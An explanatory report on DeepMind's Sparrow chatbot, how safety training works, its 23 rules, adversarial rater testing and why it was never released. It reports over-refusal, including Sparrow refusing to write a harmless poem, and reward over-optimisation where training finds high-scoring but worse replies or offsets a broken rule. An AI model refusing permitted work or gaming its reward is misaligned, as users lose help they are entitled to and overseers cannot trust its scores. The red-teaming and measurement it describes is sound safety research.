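# From DeepMind Safety Research to Gemini Production Models

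## DeepMind, Google's chatbots and the stages of safety training

Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, builds Gemini, the family of language models behind Google's chatbot of the same name and AI features in other Google products. It also publishes research on AI safety. Much of the safety research on chatbots aims to stop them from helping with crimes, insulting people, inventing facts or passing themselves off as human. DeepMind, one of the two laboratories that became Google DeepMind, was publishing such work before Google offered the public a chatbot. The people who did this research and the people who built Google's first chatbot worked in different organisations, so whether the work reached Gemini depends partly on how that history unfolded.

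### Two laboratories

Google had two AI laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain, until they merged in April 2023. Demis Hassabis and two colleagues founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Google Brain was a team inside Google Research, headquartered in the United States. The technology news site The Next Web wrote in its report on the merger that the two labs had developed an internal rivalry.

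Google and DeepMind each built their own conversational model. Google trained LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) on conversations, and Google Research's *LaMDA* describes how researchers also fine-tuned it to look up facts in an outside source. DeepMind trained its chatbot, Sparrow, to give useful answers while following a set of rules. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) introduced Sparrow as "a research model and proof of concept", and DeepMind never released it to the public. Google used LaMDA to launch its own chatbot, Bard.

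The merger put both groups under Hassabis. Computing power was a large part of the reason. Hassabis told Alyson Shontell, Fortune's editor-in-chief, that even Google did not have enough computing power for two frontier projects (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*). In a note to staff on the day of the merger, which Google published as *Announcing Google DeepMind* (Hassabis, 2023), he promised faster progress, simpler decisions and AI built "safely and responsibly", but he named no particular safety method that would pass from one side's models to the other's.

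The main dates are these:

- **18 May 2021:** Google announced LaMDA, as The Next Web (2021) reported that day.
- **22 September 2022:** DeepMind published its work on Sparrow.
- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free "research preview", which OpenAI (2022) said would help it learn the model's strengths and weaknesses.
- **6 February 2023:** Google's chief executive announced Bard and opened it to trusted testers (Pichai (2023), in *An important next step on our AI journey*, called it "experimental"). The first members of the public got access on 21 March.
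- **20 April 2023:** Google merged DeepMind and Google Brain into Google DeepMind.
- **6 December 2023:** Google announced Gemini 1.0, the merged laboratory's first Gemini generation, and began running Bard on one of its models.
- **8 February 2024:** Google renamed Bard. Since then "Gemini" has meant both the chatbot and the models underneath it.
- **November 2025:** Google released Gemini 3 Pro.
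- **30 September 2026:** Google unveiled Gemini 4 Argon. According to Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, only a small group of cybersecurity partners got it at first. Consumers and developers followed on 13 October, the date of the post by Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*.
- **November 2026:** Google added three more Gemini 4 models: Carbon on 10 November, Hydrogen on 12 November and Neon on 18 November.

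Neon was the newest Gemini 4 model in early December 2026. Constantin reported in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (2026) that it was replacing Argon in the Gemini app. Google was also offering Hydrogen in Search, according to EconoTimes' *Google introduces three Gemini 4 models in November AI update* (2026). "Gemini 4" therefore covers several production models (versions released to users or paying developers), and a finding about one may not hold for another.

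### One request through the stages of training

DeepMind demonstrated its chatbot Sparrow with an example in which a user asks how to hotwire a car. Sparrow declined, replying that its training ruled out advice that could lead to breaking the law, and offered to talk about something else. Several stages of training shape a reply like this, each in a different way.

**Pretraining** is the first and largest stage. The developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text, and the model learns to predict which word comes next. That text will include repair forums, crime novels and locksmiths' advice, so the model learns a good deal about ignition wiring. Pretraining doesn't teach it to withhold any of this. A model fresh from pretraining will respond to the hotwiring question with whatever text is likely to follow it, which might be instructions, a joke, a telling-off or more questions about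 cars. Developers can remove some dangerous material beforehand, but this has limits. Google conceded in *LaMDA*, the post announcing the model, that people could misuse a model even when its developers had carefully vetted the training text.

**Post-training** is all the training after pretraining that turns the model into a usable assistant. It usually begins with **supervised fine-tuning (SFT)**, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. For ChatGPT, OpenAI had human trainers write whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. A trainer might write the hotwiring question and then a polite refusal that suggests calling a locksmith. The model is still learning to predict the next word, but now from examples of good behaviour, so a refusal becomes the likely continuation. However, an example shows the model one acceptable reply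 without showing how much better it is than another, and no team can write an example for every way of asking how to hotwire a car.

Comparisons supply some of what the examples lack. The developer has the model write several replies to the hotwiring question (say, wiring instructions, a curt refusal, and a refusal with the locksmith's number) and asks people to rank them. A second model, the **reward model**, then learns to predict those judgements by giving each reply a score. In the standard formulation, if reply A has the score *r*(A) and reply B the score *r*(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

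P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

If two responses have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a judge would choose either one. If the helpful refusal scores two points more than the curt one, it predicts that about 88% of judges would choose the helpful refusal. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the choices people made. The reward model only scores responses, and users don't interact with it. For Sparrow, DeepMind trained one model on people's preferences and a separate one to recognise broken rules.

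In **reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)** the chatbot practises against these grades. It writes a reply to the hotwiring question, the reward model scores the reply, and an algorithm changes the chatbot's weights slightly so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The developer repeats this over a great many prompts. A common version of the method maximises

*r*(reply) − β × (drift from the SFT model),

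where the drift term measures how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved from where SFT left them, and β sets how heavily that counts. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates human judgement. With enough practice a chatbot can find replies that score well and that people would not in fact like. OpenAI put ChatGPT's wordiness down partly to over-optimisation of this kind, and partly to trainers who preferred longer answers.

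The same thing can go wrong with safety. If the people comparing replies nearly always favour refusals when a question mentions car theft, the chatbot may also refuse to tell an owner how to stop thieves from hotwiring their car. Declining a harmless request because it looks harmful is called **over-refusal**. OpenAI reported a related trade-off when it launched ChatGPT, saying that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. **Safety fine-tuning** is the part of post-training that tries to make the model follow safety policies and still answer harmless questions. It need not be a separate stage, since much of it can consist of adding harmful requests, and harmless ones that resemble them, to the examples, comparisons and practice prompts described above.

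After training, the developer can put **filters** around the model. A filter can check the request before the model receives it, or the reply before the user sees it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT with a filter that warned about or blocked some kinds of unsafe content, and said it expected the filter to miss some cases and wrongly flag others. A **probe** is a small classifier that does a similar job using the model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes while it processes a request. It can check them for signs that the request is harmful, for example.

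A user who asks about hotwiring and gets a refusal cannot tell whether it comes from an example the model learned to imitate, many rounds of RLHF, or a filter that stopped the question before the model processed it. This makes it hard for outsiders to trace research into a product, because a safety paper usually concerns one of these mechanisms and the user sees only their combined result.

### Four routes from research to product

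DeepMind's safety research could reach Gemini most directly through a training technique. If Gemini's developers adopted a DeepMind paper's method for collecting human judgements, or for turning them into rewards, that method would shape Gemini's weights. It would then affect every conversation, though users couldn't recognise it.

Research can also contribute a **test**. Safety researchers write a set of hostile prompts, or develop a procedure for attacking a model, and the product team runs it on each candidate version. The test might produce a **rule violation rate**, the share of test conversations in which testers get the model to break a given rule. Another language model, called an **autorater**, often grades the results. A test doesn't change the model's weights, but a bad score can lead to more training or delay the release, so a good test may affect the product as much as a training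 method does. Some of the scores appear in **model cards**, the short documents that Google publishes with its models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) says they are meant to provide essential information, including known limitations, mitigations and safety performance.

A **component that runs beside the model**, such as a filter or a probe, is the easiest thing to add late, because the developer can attach it to a trained model or remove it without any retraining. Its effect may depend on where a person uses the model, since a company can run one set of filters in its own app and another for developers who build on the same model.

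Finally, **people change jobs**, and the merger moved several at once. BigDATAwire (2021) credited Google's LaMDA announcement to Eli Collins and Zoubin Ghahramani; two years later Hassabis brought Collins into the new unit's leadership as vice president of product and Ghahramani into its research leadership. Koray Kavukcuoglu, to whom Ghahramani was to report, has run Google DeepMind and overseen Gemini's development since August 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. People can also take knowledge out of a company. Jan Leike, who is named in the acknowledgements of OpenAI's ChatGPT post, had earlier worked on learning from human feedback at DeepMind. People often bring a sense of which methods work and which are a waste of time. That can matter a great deal to a product, but it is rarely documented, and a new job title does not prove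 that someone brought any particular method with them.

### Three strengths of evidence

Sometimes **the developer says that a method is in production**. This is usually the best evidence that the method is used, since the developer knows what it trained and outsiders do not. A sentence that names the method and the model version can be right or wrong, but "Our research informs our models" commits a company to almost nothing. Even a precise statement soon goes out of date. Google began replacing Argon with Neon in the Gemini app about five weeks after opening Argon to everyone. Evidence that a method is in use also doesn't show that it does much good.

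Measuring how much a safety method helps requires testing the production model with and without it. Suppose testers get hotwiring instructions or similar content in 10 of 100 conversations without the method and in 4 of 100 with it, while the model still answers harmless questions about cars as often as before. Testers can attribute the difference to the method if nothing else changed and there were enough conversations to rule out chance. This comparison gives the strongest evidence of a method's effect, but outsiders can seldom make it because they can question Gemini but cannot train a second Gemini with one step left out. Researchers often run the comparison on a smaller or older model instead, which is useful but doesn't show whether the production model's other training already has the same effect.

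The weakest evidence is that **a published method resembles what the product does**. ChatGPT appeared ten weeks after Sparrow and was trained in broadly the same way. In both cases, people compared replies, a reward model learned from the comparisons, and reinforcement learning used that model to train the chatbot. But OpenAI took the method from its own InstructGPT, which it had introduced months before Sparrow, and both laboratories were building on earlier work, some of which their researchers had published together in 2017. So the use of reward models and RLHF in Gemini's training would not by itself show that Sparrow influenced it. A less common feature, such as a separate model that checks for broken rules, would be stronger evidence, though Google's engineers could have arrived at that on their own too.

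## How Sparrow worked and what it scored

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) built Sparrow to test whether people give better feedback on a chatbot when they judge one specific fault at a time and can see the evidence behind its answers. They described the work in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, which Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu co-authored as research advisers. Google's LaMDA team had already collected ratings rule by rule, as Sparrow's team did, but had not trained on them that way.

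### A prompted model and 23 rules

Sparrow began as Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) introduced Chinchilla and showed that it beat Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model four times its size, on a wide range of tests. Chinchilla had only been pretrained, so the researchers got it to behave like a chatbot by putting a hand-written prompt before every conversation. The prompt described a polite, knowledgeable assistant and included a sample conversation in which the assistant answered factual questions, suggested seeing a doctor about a tingling leg and explained that it had no family. Chinchilla then continued in the same style. The researchers used this prompted model, with no further training, as the baseline for most of their comparisons.

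The researchers then wrote 23 rules. Two forbid stereotypes and microaggressions, five cover hate and harassment, and four tell the model not to pose as human or build a relationship with the user. Seven concern misinformation, including medical, legal and financial advice. Four cover basic helpfulness, such as staying on topic, and the last is a catch-all against harmful statements, which the researchers added for an experiment. They kept each rule short enough for a rater to understand without reading the others. Some rules also state what is allowed. Under the medical rule, Sparrow must not offer medical advice or seem to have a doctor's expertise, but it may discuss general questions about biology and medicine.

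The baseline model rarely produced harmful text unless a user provoked it, so the researchers couldn't base the harm rules on its mistakes. They used published lists of harms instead, and consulted an in-house lawyer on the rules about advice. They were testing a method and did not claim their list of rules was complete.

*STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), a later Google DeepMind study, produced a different set of rules from Sparrow's by holding focus groups with 44 people from four groups in the United States: women, Latino people, African Americans and Southeast Asians. The participants discussed sample chatbot conversations, and the researchers turned their comments into 38 rules. Ten of these concerned impartiality and five concerned avoiding harm, whereas Sparrow's 23 rules included one on impartiality and nine on avoiding harm. The participants also wanted a chatbot to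 admit uncertainty and to link to its sources. Part of the difference may be because the researchers deliberately left out the most toxic conversations, which might have prompted more rules about abuse.

### Two jobs for the raters

The Sparrow team recruited paid raters through an online platform and gave them two kinds of work. In the first, a rater read an unfinished conversation and chose the best of several possible next replies, most often four. The chosen reply became part of the conversation, and the rater moved on to the next turn. A model also wrote the user's lines, and raters chose among those in the same way. This produced about 50,000 comparisons, and the team added about 23,000 from an earlier project.

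For the other job, a rater saw one rule, such as the one against making assumptions about the user, and tried to steer a conversation so that Sparrow would break it. The same rater then judged whether Sparrow had broken the rule, on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". The researchers collected 14,576 of these conversations.

Giving raters a single rule to attack let the researchers collect data where they lacked it. In a separate test, raters attacking a particular rule were more likely to get the model to break it than raters trying to draw out any kind of harm, even though the second group saw the specific rules as examples. The difference was especially clear for financial advice, which people don't readily think of as a harm.

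Some of this work was unpleasant, so the team limited how many conversations it collected on the more offensive topics and let raters skip any task without penalty. In 12 of 533 surveys after probing tasks, raters said the work was worse for their well-being than similar work without harmful language.

### Evidence beside the answer

A rater who doesn't know the radius of the Earth can't tell whether a chatbot has stated it correctly, and may reward a confident tone instead. DeepMind had worked on this problem earlier in 2022 with GopherCite, a version of Gopher that answered questions and quoted a web page in support. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, ensured the quotes were genuine by restricting the model, while it was quoting, to text that appeared word for word in the source. Raters then judged whether each answer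 was *plausible*, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and *supported*, meaning the quote was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true.

GopherCite's answers met both standards 80% of the time on a set of short factual questions and 67% of the time on questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers could raise these figures by having the system reply "I don't know" whenever its best answer got a low score from the reward model. When it skipped about 30% of the questions, the rates on the rest rose to roughly 90% and 80%.

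However, a supported answer can still be false. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit false answers from models, raters found 59% of GopherCite's answers supported and plausible but only 22% truthful and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Requiring a supporting quote makes such mistakes more likely, because it is hard to find a page to quote saying that Red Bull doesn't give people wings.

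Sparrow used the same idea in conversation. When it wrote a search query, a program sent the query to Google and pasted a passage of up to 500 characters from a result into the conversation. Raters saw the passage beside Sparrow's answer. They chose between answers with and without evidence, so their choices also trained the system to search when it was worthwhile. Sparrow could not misquote the passage, because the program had pasted it in, but it could still misread it. In one conversation it found a web page that rated swimming 7.88 out of 10 for speed, and told the user that swimmers cover 100 metres in 7.88 seconds.

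### Two reward models and one score

The researchers made both kinds of reward model from Chinchilla. They trained the **preference model** on raters' choices between replies. Each comparison also included a reply from another conversation, so that the model would learn to give off-topic replies lower scores.

The **rule model** takes a conversation and the text of one rule, and estimates the probability that Sparrow followed the rule by answering a yes-or-no question at the end of the transcript. Because the rule is part of the input, one model can handle all 23 rules. The researchers thought hundreds or thousands of rules would need a different design.

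Sparrow used both models each time it replied. It drafted four answers without searching and four more from search results, then showed the user whichever of the eight had the highest score. Choosing among drafts like this is called **reranking**. The score was

score = e^R / (e^R + e^avg) × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n),

where R is the draft's preference score, avg is the average preference score on a set of test examples, and each p is the estimated probability that the draft follows one of the n rules. The first part is 0.5 for a draft of average appeal and approaches 1 as the appeal increases. The second part is the geometric mean of the rule probabilities.

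An example with invented numbers shows how the preference and rule scores combine. Suppose answer A's preference score is one point above average. The rule model gives it a 0.99 probability of following each of 22 rules, but only 0.10 for the last one, say the rule against medical advice. Answer B has an average preference score and gets 0.99 on all 23 rules.

- **Answer A:** the preference part is e/(e + 1), or 0.73. The rule part is (0.99²² × 0.10)^(1/23), or 0.90. The score is about 0.66.
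- **Answer B:** the preference part is 0.50 and the rule part is 0.99. The score is about 0.50.

Sparrow would give the user answer A, although the rule model predicts that A probably breaks the medical rule. The other 22 rules and A's greater appeal outweigh that rule. With the rest of the example unchanged, Sparrow would choose B only if the predicted probability that A follows the medical rule fell below about 0.00016.

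The outvoting happens because the formula takes the 23rd root of the product. If it only multiplied the probabilities together, B would win by about 0.40 to 0.06. But the rule model makes mistakes, and with 23 rules to check, a single false alarm could then make a good answer lose. The geometric mean reduces the effect of false alarms, but it also reduces the effect of real violations, and it gives a threat no more weight than needless repetition. Glaese and colleagues did point out that developers could change the weights later, because the judgements had been collected rule by rule.

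### Training by conversation

Reranking slows every reply and takes more compute because the model has to write eight drafts, so the researchers also trained Sparrow to write better drafts. They began with supervised fine-tuning on replies that raters had preferred, and on Sparrow's turns from good conversations in which a rater had tried and failed to make it break a rule.

Reinforcement learning came next. Sparrow wrote one reply at a time, and the reward models scored it. Some conversations started from the Reddit questions. Others were real exchanges with raters, friendly and hostile, which the researchers cut off partway through for Sparrow to continue. A prompted copy of Chinchilla supplied additional hostile openings by listing, for example, "medical" or "sexual" questions to ask an AI. Sparrow also played both user and assistant. If one of its turns scored well enough, the conversation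 went back into the pool with that turn added, up to 12 statements. This let Sparrow practice with follow-up questions that no person had to write.

The reward for an assistant's reply was the preference score plus the average of the rule scores, with a small deduction for length and a large one for bad formatting. The researchers first put the preference and rule scores on a common scale. They also used the usual RLHF drift penalty. Because each rule makes up only one twenty-third of the rule reward, good scores on other rules can again outweigh a bad score on one, this time during training.

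To see what the rules contributed, the researchers trained versions of the model without parts of the method. Training on preferences alone made people like the replies much more but also led the model to break more rules. Adding hostile conversations to the training reduced the violations, as did adding the rule model to the reward, and doing both reduced them most. Raters still preferred the model trained with both to the baseline by a wide margin. This is good evidence that each addition helped, at least on Chinchilla.

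In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) described Sparrow as the work most closely related to their own. They had a language model judge whether replies followed the rules, and hand-labelled only 518 replies to tune its instructions. They also fitted the weights used to combine rule scores in the reward so that good replies would outrank bad ones, a step they noted was missing from Sparrow. Their model scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, against 91.7 for one trained on human feedback. This shows that Sparrow's rules informed discussion at a competitor, but it is not evidence about Gemini.

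Outvoting is still a problem in 2026. Researchers often train models against rubrics, which are checklists of weighted criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains that a reply can make up the reward lost on a critical criterion by meeting easier ones, and that training tends to push models towards doing so. One way to fix this is the veto in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), which gives a reply no reward if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Sparrow's formula did not distinguish essential rules from the rest.

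### Eight per cent under attack

The finished Sparrow used both reinforcement learning and reranking. Raters who tried to make it break a particular rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. According to DeepMind, the original prompted model broke rules roughly three times as often. This comparison covers the whole method, so it does not isolate the effect of the rules.

The test covered 18 of the 23 rules, leaving out the catch-all and the four on helpfulness. Each conversation targeted one rule, and the 8% includes only violations of that rule. If a rater was trying to get financial advice and Sparrow insulted them, the insult would not count. The raters also judged their own conversations, so after several minutes of trying to trick Sparrow, they might be too quick to declare success or might miss a subtle violation. Raters tested the baseline the same way, so the threefold difference is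 probably more reliable than the 8% itself.

A model can avoid breaking rules by refusing to answer anything, so the researchers also measured how much people liked the replies. Raters chose between replies from the model being tested and from two versions of the baseline, one that always searched and one that never did. The finished Sparrow did best on both this test and the attacks. However, raters often disagreed about which reply was best, and their agreement was 67% excluding ties.

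### What the 78% measures

Raters judged 78% of Sparrow's evidence-backed answers to be both supported and plausible. The figure comes from 220 answers to questions that, in the raters' view, called for facts. Several simpler versions did nearly as well:

| Version | Supported and plausible | Answers rated |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prompted baseline, always searching | 61% | 1,983 |
| Prompted baseline, choosing when to search | 70% | 174 |
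| Prompted baseline, best of eight drafts | 71% | 345 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, best of eight drafts | 76% | 364 |
| Reinforcement learning, best of eight drafts (Sparrow) | 78% | 220 |

The two-point gap between the last two rows is too small to show that reinforcement learning improved the evidence. The paper reports a 90% interval of 2.8 points either way for Sparrow, but with 220 answers, 2.8 points is the size of one standard error, and a 90% interval would be about 4.6 points either way. The improvement over the baseline that always searched is much larger than that.

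Sparrow's decisions about whether to look up evidence for a reply matched raters' judgments around 90% of the time, although nobody had trained it directly on that question. In a direct comparison on 121 questions, its answers were about as well supported as those of the much larger GopherCite.

Some of the researchers who built Sparrow separately checked whether its answers were true, using 100 ordinary conversations with Sparrow and 100 with a baseline that could not search. They rated about 80% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true. They rated 63% fully true, compared with 44% for the baseline. The check was small, the researchers were rating their own system, and nobody had chosen the questions to be difficult. The researchers said that anyone looking for mistakes would find them easily. Sparrow no longer fell for the Red Bull question, but when asked what firemen do to houses containing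 controversial books, for instance, it cited a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451* and answered that they burn the houses down.

### Did specific rules help?

The researchers tested their central idea, that specific rules work better than a general one, on 1,078 conversations with the prompted baseline. In about half of these, raters had tried to make the model break one specific rule. In the rest, they had targeted the general rule, which forbids any statement that could be considered harmful. Two people independently judged each conversation against each rule.

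The judges agreed more when they had specific rules to apply. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, their agreement was 0.53 on whether a conversation broke any specific harm rule and 0.37 on whether it broke the general harm rule. That is a real improvement, but 0.53 still leaves a lot of disagreement. Easy cases may explain part of the improvement, since most people can tell whether a chatbot has claimed to have a body. Agreement about microaggressions was low.

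Specific rules seemed to make better classifiers too. The researchers used 538 of the conversations to compare a rule model with a classifier that only learned to label conversations safe or unsafe. They compared the two by AUC, the chance that a classifier rates a randomly chosen bad conversation as riskier than a randomly chosen good one. The rule model scored 0.85 and the general classifier 0.77. With half the training data the scores were 0.81 and 0.69, so the rule model did better with half the data than the general classifier did with all of it. Needing less data could spare raters a good deal of exposure to unpleasant material. Some of the rule model's advantage may come from how the two classifiers were built, though. The rule model answered a written question, which draws on what Chinchilla had already learned about language, while the general classifier had a new output layer trained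 from scratch.

A list of specific rules also has gaps. Raters who tried to make Sparrow break its catch-all rule found at least 19 conversations with harms that no specific rule covered, including five with advice on killing or poisoning people, three with advice on suicide, and one with advice on committing a crime. DeepMind's demonstration of Sparrow refusing to explain hotwiring therefore doesn't show that it was following a specific rule.

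### Where the training failed

Sparrow did not improve on five of the rules, which prohibited stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. The researchers suggested several reasons. They had collected less data on some rules to protect the raters. Many of the people choosing between replies had never worked with the rules and may have unknowingly picked replies that broke them. Sparrow also often found persuasive web pages that supported a reply it should not have given.

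The lack of data can't be the whole explanation. The researchers had only 284 ratings for the rule against sexual aggression, which is not among the five, but over 1,000 each for medical and legal advice. For those two, the search results seem a more likely cause. When a user asked how to sue someone over a slap, Sparrow found an article on a legal website and explained that the user could sue for battery. The answer was well supported, but the rater marked it as a definite violation. The two parts of the method conflicted here, because evidence that made a reply more convincing also made it more like legal advice.

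Some harms appear only across many conversations. For example, a chatbot might rarely mention women when people ask about notable scientists, even if it never says that women make poor scientists. The rule model could not catch this because it judged one conversation at a time. The researchers looked for such patterns with published tests of stereotyping, scored from −1 to 1, where 0 means that a model leans neither towards nor against stereotypes.

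Reinforcement learning made Sparrow's bias scores worse on two tests. On Winogender, which tests whether a model uses gender stereotypes to work out whom a pronoun refers to, the score rose from 0.06 to 0.10. On the ambiguous questions in BBQ, where the text does not contain the answer and the model should say it doesn't know, the average score rose from 0.05 to 0.10. Scores rose in 10 of the 11 BBQ categories, with larger increases for age, disability and physical appearance. On the harder sentences in a third test, Winobias, both the baseline and the trained model were about 36 percentage points more accurate when the right answer fitted a stereotype, so this strong bias was there before the training.

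Much of the rise in Sparrow's BBQ score came from it saying "I don't know" less often, which cut its accuracy on the ambiguous questions from 87% to 65%. The score multiplies a model's lean towards stereotypes by its error rate. The error rate nearly tripled while the score only doubled, which suggests that Sparrow's wrong answers were far more numerous but no more stereotyped than before. Sparrow may have become readier to answer because people comparing replies tend to prefer an answer to "I don't know". The test differed from normal use because the researchers put five worked examples in the prompt. Without them, the model declined to answer any of the BBQ questions.

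The training also made Sparrow unhelpful in some harmless situations. It refused to write a short rhyming poem about AI, saying that it was not creative and could only answer questions. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam-style test of knowledge, did not measurably change, so the training had apparently made it less willing to do some things without reducing its knowledge. The researchers did not report how often it refused harmless requests that sound dangerous. Their preference test would have penalised needless refusals, but it started from ordinary factual questions.

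### Paid raters and the public

All the raters lived in the United Kingdom, spoke English as their first language and had at least an undergraduate degree. DeepMind acknowledged that Sparrow needed further work in other languages and cultures. A rule against insults or microaggressions may work differently among people who don't share the raters' sense of what is insulting.

The 8% also comes from raters who were told to attack one rule, so it doesn't estimate how often Sparrow would have misbehaved in public. Most people asking everyday questions aren't trying to trick a chatbot, so the rate for them could have been much lower. It could have been much higher for determined attackers, who can try as often as they like and share whatever works. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have a 57% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts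 wouldn't be independent, because people learn from their failures.

The study also couldn't show what happens when people use Sparrow in earnest. A rater who asks about a sore eye to get forbidden medical advice isn't deciding whether to see a doctor. The study didn't follow anyone who relied on Sparrow's advice, or who talked to it every day for months and grew attached to it. Glaese and colleagues also accepted that their method was limited to harms a rater can detect without much help, and wrote that the rules would "require substantial expansion and refinement before real-world usage".

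## Why Sparrow was never released

The one direct reason DeepMind gave for not releasing Sparrow, in 2022, was that the chatbot had too many flaws. A few months later Hassabis was considering a private beta, a test with a limited group of users. DeepMind never announced one, though it could have run a small test without an announcement. Neither DeepMind nor Google seems to have explained publicly what happened to the plan. The most likely reason Sparrow went no further is that Google merged its two laboratories in April 2023 and set them to work on Gemini. This is an inference from the timing and from what Hassabis said about the merger.

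### Statements from September 2022 to March 2023

Glaese and colleagues warned in their September 2022 paper that Sparrow's rules needed much more work before real use, and described the project as a base for investigating further safety measures. That month, Geoffrey Irving, one of the three researchers who supervised the project, told VentureBeat that DeepMind had not deployed Sparrow because it had "a lot of biases and flaws of other types". He wouldn't say whether it might suit a general assistant like Alexa or something more specialised, because "we're not close to there".

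Hassabis told TIME in an interview published on 12 January 2023, *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution*, that DeepMind was considering a "private beta" of Sparrow some time that year. TIME said DeepMind was delaying the release to work on features ChatGPT lacked, such as citing sources, and quoted Hassabis as saying it was right to be cautious about this.

That explanation is a little odd, because Sparrow could already show its sources in September. DeepMind may have wanted the feature to work better. Sparrow could use only one passage from one web page at a time and often copied the passage's wording. The researchers also had not checked whether the pages it found were trustworthy.

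It is also unclear whether ChatGPT prompted the plan. Perrigo (2025), who interviewed Hassabis for TIME, wrote in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* that they had spoken in November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out. The published interview compares Sparrow with ChatGPT, so at least part of the passage must have been written after the launch, but the idea of a beta could be older.

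Hassabis spoke to the Swiss newspaper NZZ at the World Economic Forum in Davos that winter. By then he was discussing a ChatGPT competitor for Google as a whole. He said it might start with a beta but could not say when (Fulterer, 2023, *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis*). The interview appeared on 6 February, the day Google announced Bard. The English version is a machine translation, so its wording may not be exact.

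In March, Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* reported that Sparrow "will be released more widely sometime this year", a firmer statement than TIME's. Axios cited TIME's interview as its source, so the article does not independently confirm that DeepMind had decided to release Sparrow.

### Flaws that DeepMind knew about

Irving's explanation is the best supported for 2022. He had supervised the work, he spoke at the time, and the paper's results are consistent with his account. For example, training had not made Sparrow better at avoiding medical advice or insults, and its scores on two tests of bias had worsened.

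He also told VentureBeat that Sparrow still needed many more rules, probably with broad ones at the top and details for particular cases below. It would have to handle other languages and cultures without giving, say, Spanish and English speakers inconsistent answers. He said DeepMind's researchers couldn't be the only people deciding on the rules, so the laboratory needed a way to involve experts and the public. This would probably take more than a few months. STELA, the Google DeepMind study that asked focus groups what they wanted from a chatbot, came out in 2024.

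The flaws don't explain why the beta didn't happen, though. Hassabis was considering it only four months after Irving's interview, and DeepMind had not announced any fixes in the meantime. A private beta is also reasonable for a flawed system, since one of its purposes is to find problems. DeepMind could have limited the number of users, told them what to expect and stopped the test if it went badly.

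### Little hurry in 2022

DeepMind needed a public launch less than a company that wanted to sell a chatbot, because it had built Sparrow partly to learn how to supervise other AI systems. Glaese and colleagues wrote that they had chosen dialogue partly "to build experience and infrastructure" for such supervision. They expected people to increasingly need an AI system's help to judge whether another system had behaved well, and they expected this help to often come through conversation.

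The researchers gave an example from their own discussions. A user who was trying to trick Sparrow asked for help finding a boyfriend, then said they wanted someone kind and caring, like Sparrow. Sparrow answered that it couldn't feel love, that the user was looking for a man, and that it was "clearly not a male". One researcher objected that Sparrow had assumed the user was a woman. A second pointed out that it had assumed only that the user wanted a boyfriend, as the user had said. The first agreed, and then another researcher noticed that Sparrow should have said clearly that it had no gender. It took several people to work out what was wrong with one short reply, and the researchers thought a capable chatbot could eventually supply some of those corrections.

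Paid raters and researchers were enough for this kind of work. DeepMind likewise presented Sparrow as a way to learn how to train safer and more useful agents, with artificial general intelligence as the eventual aim. DeepMind stated these purposes, but the idea that they delayed a release is an inference, and they certainly didn't rule one out. Hassabis told Patel (2023) in a July 2023 interview, *Inside Google's big AI shuffle*, that DeepMind had an applied team for turning research into Google features, and that it had already made hundreds of successful launches. DeepMind could have looked for a product for Sparrow if its leaders had thought one was urgent.

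DeepMind may not have expected much demand. Hassabis told Fulterer that he was surprised by how popular ChatGPT became, since Google and DeepMind already had similar systems. He later admitted a deeper misjudgement to the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, whose biography of him, *The Infinity Machine*, came out in March 2026. According to an excerpt in UX Magazine, Hassabis had doubted that a system could understand the world from text alone. He reasoned that you could read about what a glass weighs, but you would need to pick it up to really know. He now thinks language models learn more about the world from text than he expected, partly because people who have physical experience of the world give them feedback.

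This could explain why DeepMind didn't rush out a chatbot before ChatGPT, but not anything that happened after ChatGPT showed how many people wanted to use one. DeepMind wasn't ignoring language models, since it published Chinchilla, GopherCite and Sparrow in 2022.

### The cost of eight drafts

Sparrow would have been expensive to offer to millions of people, because it wrote eight drafts of every reply. A model like Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of one) it writes. That is roughly 140 billion operations per token, or 14 trillion for a 100-token reply. Eight drafts would take about 112 trillion, and the system would also have to read the conversation and search results, write the search queries and score the drafts.

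Glaese and colleagues had ways to reduce the computing resources Sparrow needed. The reward models shared 64 of their 80 layers with the chatbot, which saved memory, and checking more rules took relatively little extra computation. Reinforcement learning had also improved the drafts, so DeepMind could have offered users a version that wrote fewer of them.

That version would have been cheaper to run, but it would have given worse evidence. When the trained model wrote only two drafts, one with a search and one without, raters found 68% of its evidence-backed answers both supported and plausible, compared with 78% for the full system. The difference is probably real, since the 68% comes from 297 answers and the 78% from 220.

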